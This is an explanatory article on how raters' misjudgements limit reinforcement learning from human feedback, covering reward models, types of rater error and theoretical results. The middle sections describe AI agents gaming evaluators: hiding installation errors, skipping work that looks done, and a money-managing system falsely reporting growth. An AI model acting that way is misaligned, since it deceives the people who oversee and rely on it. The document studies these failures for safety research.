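# How raters' limited understanding of a task limits reinforcement learning from human feedback

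## How raters' judgements shape a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer fixes a reward, a number that measures success, and the system learns by trial and error to collect more of it. In RLHF, people judge samples of what the system does, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method is distinctive because people define and refine the objective during training. Training therefore pushes the system towards behaviour that people approve of, including behaviour they approve of by mistake.

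OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes an early case in which a simulated robot was meant to learn to grasp an object from the feedback of people watching it on video. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The algorithm had worked as designed, but the evaluators had preferred behaviour that only looked like grasping. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI also warned more generally that a person who doesn't understand a task well may give less helpful feedback.

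### From comparisons to a trained policy

The research behind that post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, set the pattern for much of what followed. Raters, the people whose judgements help to train or test a model, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games. They could pick the better clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. Most raters were contractors who had read a task description of one or two sentences, and they took three to five seconds over an average pair. The researchers asked for preference comparisons, in which a rater chooses the better of two outputs, because people found it much easier to compare outputs consistently than to give consistent absolute scores.

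Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour to make. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the built-in reward, because people gave credit for useful progress that the designers' formula had missed. But on the game Qbert, the system trained on real human feedback never got past the first level. With simulated feedback computed from the true score, it eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate.

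*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of the procedure for language models. It describes the three steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. Finally, they trained the language model, now called the policy (a rule for choosing outputs), to produce responses that score highly.

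Turning choices into scores requires some rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. In its original form each item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of both. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the version that reward models use, where the strength of a response is the exponential of its score r:

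P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Conversely, if raters choose A over B with probability p, A's lead is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

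Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices that raters made. The penalty for a single comparison is −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response), which is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the other. This calculation does not take into account whether the rater's choice was correct. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) also point out, in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, that the formula was made for matching players in games, and that it remains unclear why it should suit language models, where each response is compared with very few others.

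Optimising the policy needs no further human labels. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can run off into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

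r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve more trust. So the penalty guards against bad predictions of what raters would say. Against raters who would say the wrong thing it helps only by slowing the policy down.

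### What is wanted, what raters approve, what the model predicts

The word "reward" can mean three things in RLHF, and much confusion about the method comes from not distinguishing them. It can refer to any of the following: what developers or users want, such as a grasped object or a true answer; what raters approve; or the reward model's score, which is a prediction of that approval.

The gap between what raters approve of and what the reward model predicts they will approve of is the easier one to measure, because the raters' choices are recorded. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had trained on. Better data and larger models can narrow this gap. But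 even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would have rewarded the robot hand for hovering in front of the object, because the raters approved of that behaviour.

A gap between what raters approve of and what researchers want shows up only when someone checks the raters. Stiennon and colleagues had reason to check theirs, because an earlier summarisation project, which they quote, had reported "a mismatch" between the quality its researchers wanted and the quality its labelers were judging. The labelers liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often labelers agreed with researchers. These steps bring labelers' approval closer to what the researchers want, provided the researchers can themselves tell a good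 summary from a bad one.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* when they explain how a model can game its evaluators. The model's reward follows human approval, so output that wins approval without being good still earns reward. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on the subject, calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy". High accuracy on held-out comparisons is evidence that the reward model predicts raters' judgements well, but not that those judgements were right.

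### Four ways a rater can fall short

Raters approve the wrong things for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In a theoretical paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) distinguish three obstacles: a person may not see everything the system did, may lack the competence to judge it, or may not have full access to their own standard of what is good. Research on survey answers adds the possibility that the person has no view at all.

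A rater can see a model's whole output and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a reader may have in full but lack the competence to check. More time may not help. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limit of RLHF, which better practice can reduce but not remove, and they expect it to get worse as models become more capable than their raters.

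Some raters would judge correctly if they could see the relevant facts, a problem called partial observability. In the robot hand example, anyone could tell whether the hand had grasped the ball if they had a second camera angle. Partial observability covers the later effects of an output as well as hidden actions. Ouyang and colleagues at one time asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. Casper and colleagues add that a rater short of time or attention is in much the same position as one who never received the information. There are also mathematical results on what a system can learn from raters with a partial view.

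Raters do not always know which criterion to apply. Some instructions are underspecified, meaning that they leave open which of several responses counts as good. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each rater can be consistent, so asking the same person twice will not reveal the problem. InstructGPT's labelers also had to guess what users meant, because they had not written the prompts themselves, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers could misread a user's intent. The project's top priority also changed from helpfulness, when labelers were producing training data, to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

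People usually answer a question even when they have no opinion about it. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that when people were asked the same political questions again some time later, many gave answers that bore little relation to their earlier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses. One person had rated the same routine reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. They had picked those cases for their inconsistency, so the proportion is a poor guide to how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

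Real cases often mix these. A rater who cannot follow a piece of code may also be unsure whether the instructions reward brevity, and may choose more or less at random. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. Adding white lines to the video solved the robot hand problem because the raters' only difficulty was judging depth. Hiring robotics experts to watch the original footage would probably have helped very little.

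### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Raters' random errors do no lasting damage, because they are equally likely in either direction and cancel out as judgements accumulate. Systematic errors lean one way, so collecting more judgements of the same kind does not remove them.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that reads fluently. A share k of the raters know the subject and always choose the correct answer. The others go by how the answers read, and pick the wrong one 65% of the time. The correct answer then wins with probability

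k + 0.35 × (1 − k) = 0.35 + 0.65k

If raters who know the subject always choose the correct answer and the others choose it 35% of the time, the correct answer wins 54.5% of comparisons when 30% of raters know the subject. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its score is higher by ln(0.545 / 0.455), or about 0.18, so training favours it. If only 20% know the subject, the correct answer wins 48% of comparisons and the wrong answer scores higher. The switch comes at a little over 23%. If the uninformed raters instead choose each answer equally often, the correct answer wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5k, where k is the share of raters who know the subject. This is above one half for any k above zero.

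| Share who know the subject (k) | Correct answer wins, others lean to the wrong one | Score lead of correct answer | Correct answer wins, others guess evenly | Score lead of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.5% | −0.34 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 30% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 0.73 | 75% | 1.10 |

Collecting more labels makes the 48% figure more precise but no more accurate. With 100 independent judgements, the correct answer would still come out ahead by chance about three times in ten. With 10,000, the chance of that falls to roughly three in 100,000. In this example, a developer who responds to doubtful data by collecting more from the same pool of raters would make it nearly certain that the wrong answer comes out ahead.

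Optimisation then magnifies small leads. Under the penalised objective above, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(lead / β). If a model starts by giving each answer half the time and β is 0.05, the optimal policy gives the correct answer about 97% of the time when 30% of raters are informed, but about 17% of the time when 20% are. Actual training is messier, partly because policies seldom reach the optimum and partly because a reward model scores a response by features it shares with many others, rather than by counting votes on a single pair. The 48% is better read as the result over a whole class of questions on which raters lean the same way.

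Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistaken raters by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people slip up at some constant rate even when the difference is obvious. That is sensible for random error, but to correct for a lean, a developer has to know which way the raters lean. Applied to the 48% in the example, the adjustment gives (0.48 − 0.05) / 0.9, or about 47.8%, which is slightly further from the truth.

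There is reason to expect raters' errors to lean in one direction in practice. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across raters, for instance when many of them prefer evasive answers because they were asked to choose text that meets certain constraints. Inconsistent ratings may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

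Nobody had established which prompts were harmful, so the more consistent raters may simply have been stricter. Some of the pattern could also be an artefact of the rating scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model. However, the finding does undermine the assumption that inconsistent ratings cancel out when averaged.

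### What agreement between raters can reveal

Developers often check their data by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often different people give the same verdict. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

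These are raw percentages, and they flatter the raters. Two people tossing coins over a pair of responses would agree half the time. A chance-corrected measure, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known, asks how much of the room above luck the raters actually covered:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When agreement between raters is corrected for chance, 0 means they agree no more often than they would by luck, and 1 means they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, as in a simple choice between two responses in random order, raw agreement of 72.6% becomes 0.45. The correction lowers the figure more when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each accept 90% of outputs, regardless of content, will agree 82% of the time. If their observed agreement is 85%, the corrected value is about 0.17.

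Even a corrected figure measures agreement, not accuracy. In the invented example, if nobody in the pool knows the subject and everyone picks the fluent wrong answer 95% of the time, two raters agree on 90.5% of comparisons, for a corrected value of 0.81, and their judgements train the model to be wrong. If 20% of the pool know the subject and the rest guess evenly, two raters agree only 52% of the time, but the correct answer is still chosen more often. Low agreement can point to random error or to raters applying different criteria. An error that everyone shares produces high agreement, just as competence does, so finding it takes a gold label, a verdict reached by slower or better-informed means than the rater had.

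### Where human judgement enters training in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. The opening chapter of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, lists three main methods for turning a raw language model into a usable one: training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third, a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running a test on code. Developers use preferences when, as Lambert puts it, there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer or which tone is kinder.

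According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined automatically checked problems with reward models trained on general preferences. Other AI models now supply some preference judgements, though Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown. Besides comparing responses, people mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preferences remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

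This division of labour probably changes which shortfalls matter most. Automatic checks handle many of the questions that have a definite answer. Raters are left with a larger share of questions about tone, value and harm, where the criterion is vague and some people have no settled view, and with long or specialised work that no program can grade. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well raters handle this work. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

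## What can be proved about learning from raters who misjudge

In the robot hand example, evaluators approved of the wrong behaviour because of a bad camera angle, and a small change to the scene fixed the problem. Several groups of researchers have asked more generally whether training must go wrong when raters misjudge, even with unlimited data, and whether a learning system could undo a rater's errors if it knew what they were. Their answers are theorems about idealised raters, so how well they apply to real people depends on how closely people resemble those raters.

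### What RLHF rewards when raters see only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater with sound values and an incomplete view. Let s stand for everything that happens in one run of an AI system, and G(s) for how good that run is by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run that could have produced the log. The rater judges the run by its apparent value, which is the average of G over those possibilities:

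G_obs(s) = sum over possible runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Given two logs, the rater chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent values as the scores. The rater makes random slips, as in the usual theory, but otherwise reasons carefully, so any other error must come from a wrong belief about what happened.

Standard RLHF fits the reward model as if raters' choices reflected what the system did, without accounting for what raters believe it did. This works when raters see everything. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that enough comparisons then determine the value of every run, apart from a constant, because each choice probability fixes the difference between two values. When raters see only logs, the same calculation recovers differences in apparent value, meaning the value raters believe a run has, so two runs with identical logs get the same score even if the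 system acted differently. Lang and colleagues conclude that with unlimited comparisons, and provided each run always produces the same observation, the policy that RLHF treats as best is the one with the highest average apparent value.

The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced the runs and reasoned perfectly about the probabilities, because average apparent value would then equal average true value. Such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at any logs, by working out how well the policy does on average. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic.

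### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value falls below its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues average each error over the runs a policy produces and use the averages to define two kinds of bad behaviour.

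A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are both higher. Such a policy gains approval by making things look better than they are. The definition depends only on errors and values, so a policy can meet it without intending to deceive.

Overjustification means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, but also a lower true value. The policy loses too much true value by informing the rater. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor reporting last week's work. Fifteen minutes would have been enough, and they never discuss what to do next.

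Their main theorem, which connects these definitions to training, again assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is best by true value but not by apparent value with one that is best by apparent value but not by true value. Compared with the first policy, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

For any policy, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows. It can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation together with the rise in apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with the fall in true value is called overjustification.

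The theorem gives no minimum for how much value is lost, so the loss could be tiny. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem also arises in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Two installation jobs

Lang and colleagues work through two small examples in which an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log.

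One agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if the installation succeeds and costs 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden in this way costs a further c points, because the rater dislikes concealment. Suppose the log reports that the drivers went in and then stops. Either the agent left it there, for a total of 1, or CUDA failed silently, for a total of −4 − c. If the rater gives a hidden failure probability q, the apparent value is

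(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4 − c) = 1 − q(5 + c)

An open failure is worth −4, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding the failure looks better whenever q, the rater's probability that silence means concealment, is below 5 / (5 + c). If c is 1, q must exceed five-sixths, or about 83%, for open logging to look better. If CUDA installs successfully half the time and q is also one-half, the open agent earns 3.5 points on average and appears to earn the same, while the agent that hides errors earns 3.0 but appears to earn 4.5.

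Making raters more suspicious can also lead RLHF to select the wrong behavior. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and keep 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values the resulting log at −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA averages −2.5, since the rater can see from its log that nothing was hidden. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though it usually fails.

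The other agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Python alone is worth 1 point, Python with NumPy is worth 6, and a failed attempt at NumPy brings the total to 0. By default the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so the log is the same whether the agent installed NumPy or never tried. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the rater would rather not read one, so the agent loses a point for it when the installation succeeds.

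With a 50% chance of success, the quiet installation is best, at 3 points on average, but RLHF never selects it. An agent that skips NumPy always leaves the ambiguous log, while an agent that tries quietly leaves it only when it succeeds and shows an error when it fails. If the rater gives silent success a probability above 30%, the agent learns to skip the installation and is rewarded as if it might have done it, while below 30% it learns to produce the unwanted log.

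The table shows the four cases that Lang and colleagues simulated, with both penalties set at 1 point. Each pair of figures is the average true value, then the average apparent value.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Truly best behaviour | What standard RLHF selects | What a learner that knows the rater's belief selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install openly (3.5, 3.5) | Install and hide errors (3.0, 4.5) | Install and hide errors |
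| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop after drivers (1.0, −4.4) | Install openly (−2.5, −2.5) | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Install quietly (3.0, 2.75) | Skip NumPy (1.0, 5.5) | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Install quietly (3.0, 0.75) | Install with detailed log (2.5, 2.5) | Install quietly |

Lang and colleagues also varied the penalties and beliefs to see where the learned behaviour would switch. In the CUDA task it switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy task it did so in all but four settings.

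### When knowing the rater's belief is not enough

The last column of the table shows what happened when Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the reward model's training. This lets the system attribute the rater's approval to what the rater thought had happened instead of what did happen. The system then found the truly best behaviour in three of the four cases where standard RLHF had failed.

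This is only a proof of concept, because the rater was simulated, the system was given the rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, and each task had only a few possible runs. The theory did not guarantee the right result in one of the three successes, the CUDA task with a 10% chance of success, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

The remaining failure occurs because a successful CUDA installation prints the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are actually worth 11 points. But if the rater thinks they are equally likely, values of 21 for success with errors suppressed and 1 for success without would give the same average and fit every choice the rater could make. A system that learned these values would suppress errors, and no further comparisons could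 correct it.

Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the rater's belief, the rater's choices determine the true values only up to a constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity. This set contains every change to the values that averages to zero under every belief the rater forms and that some assignment of rewards to individual steps could produce. In the CUDA task, one such change adds 10 to the value of one kind of success and subtracts 10 from the other.

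The NumPy task has no ambiguity, although the rater is uncertain there too. The system can work out the rewards for individual steps from other logs and add them to get the value of installing Python and then stopping. It can then subtract that value from the rater's average to find the value of a silent success.

Lang and colleagues construct an ambiguous case in which a valuation that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than maximising apparent value would. When there is no ambiguity, they prove that small enough errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred values. This matters because nobody will ever know a real rater's beliefs exactly.

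### Modelling beliefs about features

A bigger practical problem is that people don't hold probabilities over every possible sequence of events inside a computer. In the later paper that distinguished three obstacles to good feedback, Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with a model closer to how people think. A rater cares about certain features of a system's behaviour, such as whether a proof is correct, and forms an impression of how far each is present. The value of the behaviour is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater cares about it. This model covers raters who lack competence as well as those who lack information.

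Suppose a rater values a working program at 10 points and a tidy one at 2. If the rater believes that all tidy programs work and all untidy ones fail, every program scores either 12 or 0. Nobody can tell from these scores how the 12 points divide between working and tidiness. But if the rater also sees a tidy program with a test report showing that it fails, the rater gives it 2 points, which shows that tidiness is worth 2 and working is worth 10.

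Lang and Forré's theorem generalises this. The feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's true features are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater at some point believed they saw. In the example, an untidy program that works is the combination "working and tidy" minus the combination "tidy only". The rater could have been wrong about every program, as long as their beliefs were varied enough and the learning system has access to those beliefs.

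The system would still need to know which features the rater has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore prove that a different model can replace the true one if it leaves no ambiguity itself and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, assuming that these translate linearly into human concepts. They leave this preliminary proposal for later experiments to test.

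### Telling values from mistakes

All of this assumes that someone has told the system what the rater believes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the system can't work this out from the rater's choices without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward, meaning what the person wants, and a planner, meaning how the person gets from wants to actions, biases included. An observer sees only the actions. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

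A rater who keeps choosing a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one may want correct answers but be unable to recognise them, or may recognise them but prefer good prose. The choices would even fit a rater who hates fluent answers and always picks the opposite of what they want. More comparisons won't settle which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the evidence makes the observer's loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

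Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, is not enough to work out what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanation that a person wants to do exactly what they do is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number distorts what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An explanation in which someone pursues a goal is also about as long as one in which they pursue the opposite goal and always choose the worst action for achieving it.

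Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about opposite goals, given a reasonable choice of programming language. They conjecture that the realistic account must be longer than the silly ones, and support this with informal argument. Whether or not the conjecture is true, a system needs what they call normative assumptions, which are starting beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

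Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the fairly modest assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They combined it with one of two others: that the person is close to optimal, or that the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Gold labels in RLHF serve much the same purpose as those known tasks. A developer can use them to see how raters err on questions with known answers, then assume that raters err in the same way on other questions.

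In Shah and colleagues' experiments, simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness moved around a small grid. Learning the bias from data could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, it required a neural network to imitate human planning, and the harm from the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

### How much a slightly wrong model costs

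In practice, a developer's model of human error is likely to be roughly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much damage the remaining inaccuracy can do. They consider demonstrations rather than comparisons, so the system infers the goal from watching a person perform a task. They also assume that the right model would identify the goal uniquely, which excludes the kind of ambiguity that Lang and colleagues found even with a perfect model of the rater.

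Their worst-case result covers any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model. They construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions that appear in the data, so a real person would have to depart from the model at just those actions to cause the same error.

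Hong and colleagues then rule out such people with a smoothness condition. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the person and the model, so a better model of people gives a tighter limit on the error. The condition is plausible, but they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

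Their experiments were reassuring. The researchers simulated people who underestimated randomness or overvalued immediate rewards, and also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the system's model of the players shifted from near-perfect play towards their actual play, the error in the inferred goal shrank without sudden jumps.

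But in each of these tasks, the unknown reward depended on a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model for language has to capture far more than one number, and the raters may share errors that nobody has thought to model. The experiments suggest that small errors in modelling the rater are unlikely to be disastrous in simple tasks. They are weak evidence about cases where the model of the rater is badly wrong. Standard RLHF may often be such a case, because it assumes that raters make only random errors.

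### Pooling raters who know different things

Real projects combine the judgements of many raters, and the reward model's input usually doesn't show who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". It could be the rater's income, knowledge or interpretation of the instructions.

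Standard preference learning provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another response, with all the other responses weighted equally. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response any score.

This can produce odd results when raters differ in knowledge. Take a question on which there is a common misconception, and three answers: a correct one, a polished wrong one and a clumsy version of the same wrong one. Suppose that 60% of raters know the subject and rank the correct answer first, the polished wrong one second and the clumsy one last. The other 40% believe the misconception, so they rank the polished wrong answer first, the clumsy one second and the correct one last.

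| Answer | Wins against correct | Wins against polished wrong | Wins against clumsy wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Polished wrong | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy wrong | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A clear majority prefers the correct answer to either wrong one, but the polished wrong answer gets the highest score because it has the highest average win rate. A fitted Bradley–Terry model would predict that it beats the correct answer about 58% of the time, but it actually does so 40% of the time. Without the clumsy answer, the correct one would have scored highest. With it, the correct answer scores highest only if more than two-thirds of raters are informed, rather than more than half. The outcome depends partly on which other responses are in the comparison set. The earlier example, in which the uninformed chose the wrong answer 65% of the time, could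 not show this effect because it had only two answers.

Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to a minority. Training on their comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. The same could happen when raters differ in what they know. If one rater in ten recognises that an answer suggests a dangerous dose of medicine, and the other nine slightly prefer how that answer reads, the dangerous answer wins 90% of its comparisons with a safe one.

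Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank responses by their average value across raters, so no algorithm can solve this problem in general. They also find that the learned ranking will normally match the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, which makes precise the idea that random errors cancel.

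The condition fails when some responses are harder to judge than others. In one of their simulations, the options with the highest average value were worth either a great deal or nothing, depending on a hidden factor. Standard preference learning followed the Borda count, which placed these options near the middle of the ranking, below safer options that were worth less on average.

Hidden context also occurs in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful output. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher for about 4% of these prompts. A model trained on both kinds of comparison, without information about which criterion applied, did so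 for 25%. When they instead trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range, the figure fell to 13%. This method helps a system to be cautious where raters disagree, but it can't detect a mistake that all the raters share, because such a mistake produces no disagreement.

### Where real raters depart from the theory

The rater in Lang and colleagues' model is in some ways more capable than real people, who don't average over every possible run and whose mistakes are not purely random. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as in the model. That seems right for raters who are hurried or don't understand the task well enough, though it is a judgement and not part of the proof.

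Lang and colleagues also assume that what the rater sees depends only on what happened. But an AI assistant that writes its own report has some control over what the rater reads. They mention, for example, a system that might manage someone's money and falsely assure them that the money is growing. Their theorems don't cover this possibility, and including it would probably make the problem worse.

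Other assumptions make the theory more pessimistic than practice. It assumes that the rater's belief about silent logs stays fixed throughout training, but real raters can compare notes, discover a trick and start to distrust it, or ask for better logs. The main theorem also applies to policies that training has optimised perfectly. Developers stop well short of that and penalise drift from the starting model, so a real policy may move only part of the way towards the behaviour that looks best to raters.

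Raters can also be wrong about what a system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car is less capable than that, this preference may send it off the cliff. A rater who underrates the car teaches it to be too cautious.

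Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater's misjudgement can harm the trained policy, in a simplified setting with noiseless preferences. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, the loss could be up to 100 times the misjudgement. In a study with human participants, they also found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Telling raters what a system can and can't do may therefore improve their feedback, even when they already see everything it did.

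Nearly all these results assume that the rater has settled values for the system to discover. The models don't fit non-attitudes well, which are answers from raters who have no opinion on the question. Siththaranjan and colleagues' framework treats such answers as noise, which is harmless only if it affects all responses alike. Non-attitudes pose a more basic problem for Lang and colleagues, who ask how to recover a rater's true values from choices that rest on false beliefs. If the rater has no view on a question, there may be no true value to recover.

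## Training experiments with deliberately flawed feedback

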